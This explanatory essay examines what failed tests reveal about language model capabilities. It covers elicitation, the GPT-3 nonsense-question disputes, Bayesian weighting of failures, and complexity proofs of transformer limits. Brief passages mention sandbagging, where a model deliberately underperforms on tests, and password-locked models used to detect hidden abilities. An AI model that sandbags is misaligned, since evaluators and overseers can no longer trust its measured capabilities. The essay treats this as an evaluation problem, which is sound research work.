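# Inferring the limits of AI systems from failed tests: capability elicitation and the forecasting of abilities not yet seen

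## What it means to say that a model cannot do something

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and today's widely used chatbots and software agents run on such models. A language model doesn't come with a list of functions, so people learn what it can do by testing it. When it fails a test, they often say "the model cannot do X". Such a statement, whether about one system or about AI in general, is a claim of inability. Developers and regulators use these claims to judge whether a model is safe to release, and forecasters use them to estimate what later models will do.

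A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester worded the question badly, withheld a tool, happened to sample a bad answer or skipped training that would have helped. Elicitation is any effort to get the best performance a trained model can give, through prompts, tools, sampling or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what better elicitation would have obtained from it. Failures caused by the set-up of the test are called spurious. Successes can also be spurious, when a model reaches the right answer through memory or a shortcut rather than the ability under test.

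### How a language model produces an answer

In a small arithmetic problem, a merchant has 48 crates of 36 tins, sells 519 tins and divides the rest equally among 13 shops. Finding how many tins each shop gets takes three steps: 48 × 36 = 1,728, then 1,728 − 519 = 1,209, then 1,209 ÷ 13 = 93.

Before the model can process the question, a small program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words, groups of digits. The model proper is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes the list of tokens so far and returns a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For the first token in the vocabulary it reads

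p₁ = exp(z₁/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. If only two tokens were in the running, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (at a temperature of zero it simply takes the top one), adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

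A model can give different answers to the same question because its output is drawn at random. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. A critic asked whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and three further tries at the same question produced a yes, a no and a "that depends". Setting the temperature to zero removes this variation, but a participant in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 can then return the same wrong answer every time, even on a prompt where drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always return the right one. This can happen because the most probable first token may begin a bad answer.

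A model's answers depend on the prompt because of how the model is trained. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, so its predictions reflect what would plausibly follow in a document that begins like the prompt. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who tested GPT-3 at length in 2020, writes that if a model answers a question about how many eyes a horse has with a knock-knock joke, the tester needs a different prompt. Gwern also reports that GPT-3's arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers contained commas, because the tokenizer then split the digits differently.

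After training a model to predict the next token, developers usually train it further, and all of this later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal is used to adjust its parameters in favour of the good ones. Post-training can turn a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, and it changes which abilities the model shows without special prompting.

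A user can also draw out much more of a model's ability without changing its parameters. Few-shot prompting puts several solved problems before the tins problem, giving the model a pattern to continue. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Without one, the network has to complete all three steps internally, within a fixed number of layers, before it produces the first digit of 93. This is called latent reasoning. With a chain of thought, the model writes 1,728 and then computes 1,209 from text that includes that number. This is why written reasoning often raises scores on such problems. Tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, carry out whole steps for the model. The software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions is called a scaffold, or harness.

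Most of these aids use inference-time compute, which is computation used when a model answers rather than when it is trained. Asking the model the same question many times also uses inference-time compute, and testers who do this often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the scoring function alone. They count the tokenizer, the sampling rule and the scaffold among the background conditions of the test. On this view, the claim that a model cannot do something is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

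### Four readings of "it cannot do X"

Suppose a model answers 87 to the tins problem, and the tester writes, "It cannot do multi-step arithmetic." That sentence could mean four things, which require very different evidence.

The most modest reading of "the model cannot do this" is that this model failed this test. The evidence for that claim is a record of the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the answer and the marking rule. A marking script that expects "93" may reject "93 tins". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer as causes of single failures, and calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, can leave the same record as a real lack of ability. For a failure to be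 good evidence of inability, the test must also represent the task. In Harding and Sharadin's scheme, a test consists of queries and a success condition for each, so a test of two-digit addition would consist of pairs of numbers and their correct sums. The tins problem also tests reading, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about arithmetic alone.

The tester may instead mean that no known way of using this model succeeds. Supporting this claim requires searching for a way that works by varying the wording, supplying solved examples, asking the model to write out its steps, changing the temperature, sampling many answers and, if the claim covers tools, providing a calculator. A poor search could miss an ability the model has, so the search also needs a control. Password-locked models serve this purpose. Researchers train them to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then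 test whether a given method brings it out without the password.

This reading also needs a standard of success, and published standards differ. For Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their quotation marks). *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires that the average score, over a range of similar questions and prompts, stay significantly above a baseline τ and hold up under small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the model's probability of solving a given task, which counts as practically impossible below a threshold ε close to zero, reliably solved above a threshold δ, and uncertain in between. If one odd prompt yields 93 every time and ninety-nine ordinary prompts yield nonsense, the model fails a standard based on the average but passes one based on the best case. A company that wants a dependable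 bookkeeping assistant should care about the average, while a safety evaluator has reason to care about the odd prompt, because a determined user may find it.

A third meaning is that no further training of this model would succeed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (intervening in the network's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. To show that training would not help, someone would have to fine-tune the model on growing sets of solved problems, try reinforcement learning, and test each time on new numbers so that the model could not rely on memorized answers. If none of this improved the results, that would be strong evidence, though it would not rule out training that nobody tried. The line between this meaning and the previous one is also unclear. Gwern found that fine-tuning GPT-2, the predecessor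 of GPT-3, both supplied missing knowledge and kept the model on a task it could already do. If a handful of examples is enough to fix the tins problem, the second explanation is more likely.

Last, the tester may mean that no system of this type will ever solve such problems. Failed tests on one model are little evidence for that. The claim needs either a general argument or an extrapolation across models. The argument could be a mathematical proof about the type of network, together with a reason to think that its assumptions hold for systems in use. For instance, a proof about networks that answer at once does not cover networks that write out their steps. The extrapolation could perhaps use a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. Such extrapolation is risky because of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models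 and present in larger ones, and whose rise could not be predicted from the smaller models. The claim also needs a definition of "type" that settles, for example, whether a language model with a calculator is still a system of the same type.

The wider claims imply the narrower ones. If no system of this type can solve the problem, then no training or prompting will make this model solve it. The narrower claims don't imply the wider ones, and most errors come from assuming they do. A single success, on new numbers and with no shortcut available, refutes the claim that systems of this type can never solve the problem. If this model succeeded through prompting alone, that also refutes all the narrower claims except that the model failed one particular test.

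### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

These distinctions began to matter in practice with GPT-3. Users generally had to fine-tune GPT-2 to get dependable work out of it. GPT-3 was 116 times larger and took on many tasks from the prompt alone. Testers were in effect programming it when they wrote the prompt, so a failure could be due to either the prompt or the model.

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a set of conversations that all began with OpenAI's default prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on trivia, but it also answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Asked which number comes before 10,000, it gave "nine thousand and ninety-nine". It wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list and then failed to reverse a list of eight numbers itself. A scaffold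 that ran the code could have removed this failure. From the arithmetic errors, Lacker drew the much broader conclusion that, as far as he knew, no neural network could learn from training data to add or multiply numbers with many digits. He also warned in the same post that prompts can change the model's behaviour drastically and that his own prompt contained no nonsense questions.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the prelude was at fault. GPT-3 was continuing a dialogue, and nothing in it indicated that the AI would ever object to a question. He added two examples and a few lines describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected the nonsense. The margin could be small. When Arram Sabeti repeated the question about bonks in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, the token "yo" had a probability of 36% and the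 runner-up, "A", had 17.5%. Made to start with "A" instead, the model wrote that a quoit has two bonks.

Sabeti then tested a longer version of the prompt at temperature zero. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The second figure slightly overstates its performance, because it includes a question that GPT-3 accepted only after Sabeti changed the prompt. GPT-3 had at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that his only two examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and adding two sensible ones fixed the error. Similar errors remained. One of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 rejected a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Its answers therefore depended partly on how closely a question resembled the examples.

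On 17 July Gwern stated the general lesson in a tweet: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that nearly every time GPT-3 had failed at something he tried, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. On his longer page, he compares the careless tester to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a sulking child and treats the score as accurate. He lists four likely causes of failure: a context too short to hold what the task requires, a poor prompt, the tokenizer, and random sampling. He would consider that language models might never solve a task only after ruling these out.

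If the remark is taken strictly, no one can ever prove that a model is unable to do something, because a critic can always propose one more prompt. Gwern himself was less strict in practice. He tested parity, the task of telling whether a string holds an odd or an even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities the model gave to each answer. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added, whereas a model close to getting the task right should favour the correct answer at least slightly. So a tester can learn something about a model from its failure if they look at more than the final output, though even this result covers only the prompts Gwern tried.

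Marcus and Davis (2020), long-standing critics of such systems, reported that GPT-3 had major faults in every domain of reasoning they tested. They had no direct access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a small number of examples for them. Gwern objected that they had first searched for failures on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3 with altered sampling, and that GPT-3 itself solved half of those cases, though it still failed the other half.

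Nonsense questions came up again in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used them against GPT-3 in *The Economist*. A LessWrong user, "rictic", responded with a shorter prompt that again asked GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Ernest Davis (2022), Marcus's earlier co-author, suspected that such a prompt made GPT-3 separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He allowed a third reply, "I don't know", added three examples to the prompt, and reported every question he ran. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is a meaningful question. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right. Davis judged this better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not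 reliable".

In the LessWrong thread *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one commenter explained why the new prompt, which warned GPT-3 about nonsense questions, proved less than it seemed to. As an illustrative guess, a model might put the chance that a question is nonsense at 1 in 10,000 without a warning and 1 in 3 with one. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, the warned model needs evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of 8, while the unwarned model needs a factor of about 40,000. Crude cues, such as words that seldom occur together, may be enough for the factor of 8. Another participant reran a list of troublesome questions, drew 20 answers to each and kept the most likely one, and most of the answers improved. It can be true both that GPT-3 had some ability to tell nonsense from sense, which the default prompt hid, and that the improved prompts made the task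 easier.

Some later models learned in training to challenge nonsense questions. Arena, a site that compares models, describes BullshitBench as a test that puts 100 nonsense questions from fields such as law and medicine to more than 80 models and has three other models grade whether each reply challenges the premise. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began to object in more than 70% of cases, and later in more than 90%, while the GPT and Gemini models lagged behind. The three graders agree only about 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but grading differences can't explain a rise from half or less to over 90%. Lacker's transcripts accurately record what GPT-3 did with one prompt, but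 they did not predict what language models could learn to do.

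## What a run of failures can and cannot show

Sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge, as Gwern remarked, but a failed test is usually evidence that a model lacks an ability. The older slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore right only if "evidence" means proof. The more likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it, the stronger the evidence from a failure. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new information, can be used to calculate how much a failure should lower the probability that the model has the ability.

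### How much one failure counts

Suppose a tester believes, before running a test, that there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability. Write p for this prior probability and d for the probability that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. Assume for now that a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

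If 30 of 100 models have the ability and the test reveals it 60% of the time, 12 of those 30 fail on average, as do all 70 of the others. The 12 make up about 15% of the 82 failures, so when a model fails, the tester's estimate of the chance that it has the ability should fall from 30% to about 15%. If the test reveals the ability 95% of the time, only 1.5 of the 30 fail on average, and the estimate falls to about 2%. The slogan is true only if the test could never reveal the ability, say because the marking script rejects every answer, since d is then zero and the estimate stays at 30%.

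Lucky guesses make a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose 70 of 100 models lack the ability and guess on a question with four options. They pass a quarter of the time, so only 52.5 of them fail on average. If the other 30 models pass 60% of the time, a model that fails has about a 19% chance of having the ability.

People who agree about what a model did can therefore disagree about what that shows, because they disagree about d. Lacker and Cammarata both knew how GPT-3 had answered the nonsense questions, but they disagreed about whether Lacker's prompt would have brought out an ability to object to them if GPT-3 had one. Testers can measure d only on models they know have the ability, such as password-locked models.

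### Why 300 attempts may be worth little more than one

A tester who has seen only failures can still put an upper bound on a model's success rate. If the model succeeds with probability r on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when r is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts the 95% upper bound at about 1% after 300 failures and no success, and at about 15% after 20 failures (the exact figure is 14%). A model with a success rate above the bound would fail every attempt less than 5% of the time.

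A strong claim that a model can't do a task requires a long run of failures. If a tester sets the threshold for practical impossibility from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 consecutive failures to support the claim. Even then, a user who can draw many thousands of answers might get a correct one, so testers also report pass@k.

The rule assumes independent attempts, but 300 attempts with one prompt are not 300 independent tests of the ability. If they all fail, that puts an upper bound only on the success rate with that prompt. Suppose a model has the ability, but only one in five sensible wordings brings it out, and those always work. A tester who picks one wording and samples 300 answers has an 80% chance of picking a bad one, in which case all 300 attempts fail. Starting from a prior of 30%, these failures lower the probability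 of the ability only to about 26%. If the model had the ability, 20 wordings tried once each would all fail only about 1% of the time, so that result would lower the probability from 30% to about 0.5%. In practice the gain is smaller, because one person's 20 wordings tend to share flaws, such as demanding an immediate answer. At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt adds almost no information after the first attempt.

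The same goes for the questions. A tester who samples 300 answers to the tins problem learns about that problem, with its particular numbers and story. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* groups test questions with similar conditions into "capability slices" and defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices. Three-step problems with numbers below 2,000 could form one slice. A run of failures across many problems in that slice, with varied wording and sampling, would be much better evidence than 300 wrong answers to the tins problem.

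### Competence and performance

The value of d depends on everything that could stop a model from displaying an ability it has. Linguists and psychologists have long dealt with this problem in people and animals. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their memory and attention are limited. An English speaker who understands no Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

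Researchers have used this distinction both to overturn apparent inabilities and to confirm them. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Experimenters removed that obstacle by showing infants puppet shows, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers had people raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. His failure was better evidence of inability than a failure to speak, because signing removed the most obvious obstacle and so raised d, in the terms used above.

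Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard, and describes three ways of achieving this, all drawn from research on image recognition:

- Researchers can give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network label it a dog. When Elsayed and colleagues made networks view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
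- They can give people the machine's limits. Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, and their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance.
- They can fit the task to each. People's recognition of an object collapses when the visible patch of the picture shrinks below a critical size, while networks seemed to decline gradually. Researchers had selected those patches for people. With patches selected for networks, Funke and colleagues found the same sharp drop in networks.

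*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a similar mismatch in a comparison of grammar in people and language models. In "The keys that the man holds are old", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "man". Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples or explanation. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have clarified the task or taught the models part of it. Either way, the people had also had help, so the first comparison could not establish that the models were worse.

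How a model has to report its knowledge can also affect whether it passes a test. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families in two ways. In the direct method, they gave a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "is" and "are". In the other, they asked the model in words which continuation was most likely. Over four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and syntax, the direct method generally gave similar or better results. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on questions about language is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the linguistic knowledge. Their models are old, and the gap may be a different size in current ones, but the problem remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model without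 post-training may be unable to answer a false-belief test (which asks what a person with a mistaken belief will do) in the required format while still assigning suitable probabilities to the possible answers. Outside testers can't always check for this, because developers may withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI did when it stopped providing some of them for a GPT-3.5 model.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They list three other kinds of cause that testers overlook. The first is a task demand unrelated to the ability being tested, such as having to answer questions about grammar. The second is too little computation during the test. They cite an experimental model that repeats an internal processing step before answering. After a few repetitions it favoured the wrong word in a sentence about glow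 sticks that didn't fit into jars, and after more repetitions it favoured the right one. The third is interference inside the network. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) found that a network could form a general method for adding while memorized answers still spoiled its results on new problems.

Testers can also set the standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's score closely but give little scrutiny to how they select and score the human equivalent. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a critic who expects near-perfect grammar from a network but ignores people's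 mistakes. A consistent tester would either excuse slips by both people and networks when something other than grammar caused them, or count slips by both under matched conditions.

### A failure that survived a fair test

Firestone did not explain every failure away. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, on simple drawings of shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

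Firestone checked this result against his three principles. Human limits could not explain the gap, because people did better. People and machines chose between the same two labels. The drawings were very simple and did not seem to favour people, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He concluded that the difference was deep, but allowed that another test might still reveal the ability.

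Later work supports his verdict on those networks but not the broadest conclusion from it. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) found that certain pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn the relation with nearly perfect accuracy, even on kinds of image they had not seen in training. It remained unclear for longer whether convolutional networks could do the same, because their performance dropped when the new drawings differed substantially from the training drawings. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) then reported that they could learn it through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. Kim and colleagues had written of a "fundamental inability" of feedforward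 networks, in which signals run only from input to output, to learn visual relations "efficiently and robustly". The later results count against the claim about robustness, but they don't show that such networks can learn the relation from six examples, as people can. The earlier test was fair and gave good evidence about the trained networks, but much weaker evidence about what other training could achieve.

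### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin argue that it is too permissive to say a model can do a task whenever some set of conditions exists in which it reliably succeeds. Under that definition, a tester could "find" almost any ability by putting the answer in the prompt. For example, if a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything.

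They therefore count only the cases in which the model "tries", meaning that its output is best explained as directed at the task. They don't mean that the model has a will. They suggest a two-part test. A change that matters to the task should change the output, so replacing 23 with 24 should produce a different sum. Irrelevant changes, such as replacing "+" with "plus", should not affect the output. The prompt that demands 57 fails the first part.

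Harding and Sharadin separate whether a model attempts a task from whether its attempt succeeds, which a single score combines. On their view, few-shot examples can get a model to attempt the intended task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to be harmless mostly makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, so a refusal to write hate speech is no evidence that the model can't write it. They also accept success after light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model, although strictly speaking the training creates a new one.

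The tester runs many questions under several sets of conditions and uses a behavioural test, chosen in advance, to discard outputs that were not attempts. The tester then concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise. The negative conclusion is too strong, because the definition covers all possible conditions and the tester has tried only several. The behavioural test can also misclassify deliberate failure. If a model were trained to return the correct sum plus one, its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would count as trying and failing to add. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that testers can't always tell from behaviour what explains an output, and may have to examine the network's internal workings.

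### Can a failure ever refute a claim of ability?

One objection to these excuses is that if a model's defenders can blame any failure on the prompt, the format or the computing budget, no test could refute the claim that the model has an ability. Forecasters and safety evaluators learn nothing from a claim that is compatible with every result.

A dispute about analogies shows why failed tests can be hard to interpret. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was rearranged, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. This explanation can be tested,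 though a sceptic could call it a convenient excuse. If it is right, the models' scores should recover when they have a reliable way to count.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns this idea into a general procedure for models that handle images as well as text. It measures performance on a task with no help, with the correct results of the preceding steps, and with false ones. In the tins problem, a tester could supply 1,728 and ask for the remaining steps. If the model then gets 93, its mistake was in the multiplication. If it still fails, multiplication can't be the whole explanation. The same precaution matters for experiments on two-step questions, where a model may fail because it lacks one of the facts.

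Bayes' rule also shows why excuses have to come before the test. Suppose a defender says beforehand that the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time. With a prior of 30%, a failure leaves a probability of about 4%. If the defender decides after the failure that the test would have revealed the ability only 10% of the time, the probability stays at about 28%. Anyone who may revise d after each result can protect any belief. Both sides should therefore agree in advance on what effort, budget and methods would make a failure count. For three-step arithmetic, such an agreement might look like this, with figures chosen purely for illustration:

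| To fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | This version of the model can solve three-step word problems without a calculator |
| Questions and marking | 400 new problems; the marking script accepts "93" and "93 tins" |
| Standard of success | At least 80% correct with the best prompt |
| Methods | Ten prompt formats, with and without solved examples and written steps; no prompt may contain the answer |
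| Budget | 20 samples per problem, up to 2,000 tokens each, with the majority answer counting |
| Effort | Two people for three days, who then stop |
| Control | The same search must bring out the ability in a model known to have it |

The testers should choose the best prompt on half of the problems and measure its score on the other half, because the best of ten scores is partly luck. They should also state the budget in their claim. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a system's information and tools could support from what it achieves within a declared budget.

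If the model fails under these terms, the result refutes the claim that it can solve such problems with these methods within this budget. A different method might still work, but anyone who claims so now has to name the method and accept a new test. If they can't name any effort or budget after which they would give up the claim, nobody else has a reason to rely on it. The agreement also binds sceptics, who can't raise the standard to 99% or decide that written steps don't count after the model reaches 80% on the new problems.

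## Proofs about what transformers can compute

A mathematical proof can cover every possible setting of a network's parameters at once, so unlike a run of failed tests, it can establish that a task is impossible for a type of system. But the proof applies to an idealized network, and real systems differ from that network in important ways.

### A fixed number of layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, and a small calculation then updates each position separately. A layer handles all positions at the same time, but the layers run one after another. A model with 32 layers therefore goes through 32 stages before it produces its next token, whether the question is ten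 words long or ten thousand.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what transformers with this design cannot compute by comparing them with circuits. A circuit here is a diagram of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

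TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A circuit like this resembles an office that can hire as many clerks as it likes but must finish every job in, say, 50 rounds of work. The office could handle a huge job if clerks could work on its parts at the same time, but not a job with a thousand steps that each depend on the one before.

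The theorem covers transformers that answer at once, have a fixed number of layers and store each number with at most about log n bits. (For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, just enough to give every position its own number.) In symbols,

problems that such transformers can solve ⊆ TC⁰

where ⊆ means "are all contained in". The proof rebuilds the network as a circuit. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain, each part of a layer becomes a small circuit of fixed depth, with majority-type gates to compute the averages. Stacking a fixed number of these gives a circuit whose depth is still fixed.

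The result depends on the assumed precision. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of the input length. For constant precision, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit, the class AC⁰, which has no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity, the task on which Gwern saw GPT-3 stay at 50:50. But this limit applies only to sufficiently long strings, and a one-layer transformer learned parity in Li and colleagues' experiments. GPT-3's failure therefore probably has another cause.

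### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a text lists swaps: places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so cup A ends up in place 5. The order matters. If the swap of 3 and 5 came first, cup A would end up in place 3. A solver therefore can't just count the swaps, as it could count the flips of a light switch to tell whether the light is on.

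A solver can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, instead of going through the list one swap at a time. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million, so the number of rounds still grows, in proportion to log n. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows at most this fast and each gate has at most two inputs.

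In 1986 David Barrington proved that a simple circuit of fixed depth can translate any NC¹ problem into the five-cup problem, which makes the five-cup problem as hard as any in NC¹. If a transformer of the kind described above could track five cups through lists of any length, the cup problem would be in TC⁰, and so would everything else in NC¹, making the two classes the same. Most theorists believe the classes differ. If they do, no setting of the parameters lets such a transformer solve the cup problem at every length.

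No one has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of n, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still list the question as open. If the two were equal, the TC⁰ theorem would not rule out anything that an efficient program can do. The impossibility result therefore depends on the assumption that they differ, which is about as safe as any unproved assumption in mathematics.

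More practical tasks also contain the cup problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking chess pieces contains it when the text gives only each move's starting and target squares. They also find it in running computer code and in following who holds which coin in a story. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) finds it in videos of objects changing places.

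### How written steps remove the barrier

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the new row after every swap: CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA. Each new row then takes only one swap, which a few layers can handle, and the model can continue for as many steps as it writes.

Feng and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They proved that transformers of bounded depth can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations unless model size grows faster than any power of the input length. In their experiments, transformers learned complete solutions when the training examples included the written steps.

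Li and colleagues proved a general version, in which a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. Each written token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes the result. They also trained small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. The models solved the task well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, the level of guessing among five answers.

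Written steps also give a model more information during training, which could have caused the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the running arrangement at every position in the input, without letting them read their own predictions. These models had the same information but did worse than those that wrote out steps, and the gap was largest for models with few layers. This supports the view that the gain comes from the extra sequential computation.

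How much computational power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many steps it may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves most of the cases below, and later work lowered the upper bound for log n steps to TC⁰.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
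| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The cup problem, and any other task for a machine with a fixed number of states; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last line means that transformers with enough written steps can solve every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently. The number of steps needed may be far too large in practice, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, since each step requires a full run of the model.

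Limits on the number of steps remain real limits. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε above zero,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

Here CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps, and ⊊ means that the left side is a proper subset of the right. So some problems that transformers can solve with about n^1.01 steps can't be solved by any transformer limited to a fixed multiple of n steps. The theorem rests on the classical result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, and it doesn't assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. It doesn't show that any familiar task is one of these problems.

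### More layers and blank tokens

A transformer can also do more sequential computation without writing, by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Such a looped transformer can repeat the block more times for longer inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that depth growing in proportion to log n is enough for the cup problem and for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point of a network to another. The TC⁰ limit therefore comes from keeping the depth fixed and doesn't apply to all reasoning that stays inside the network.

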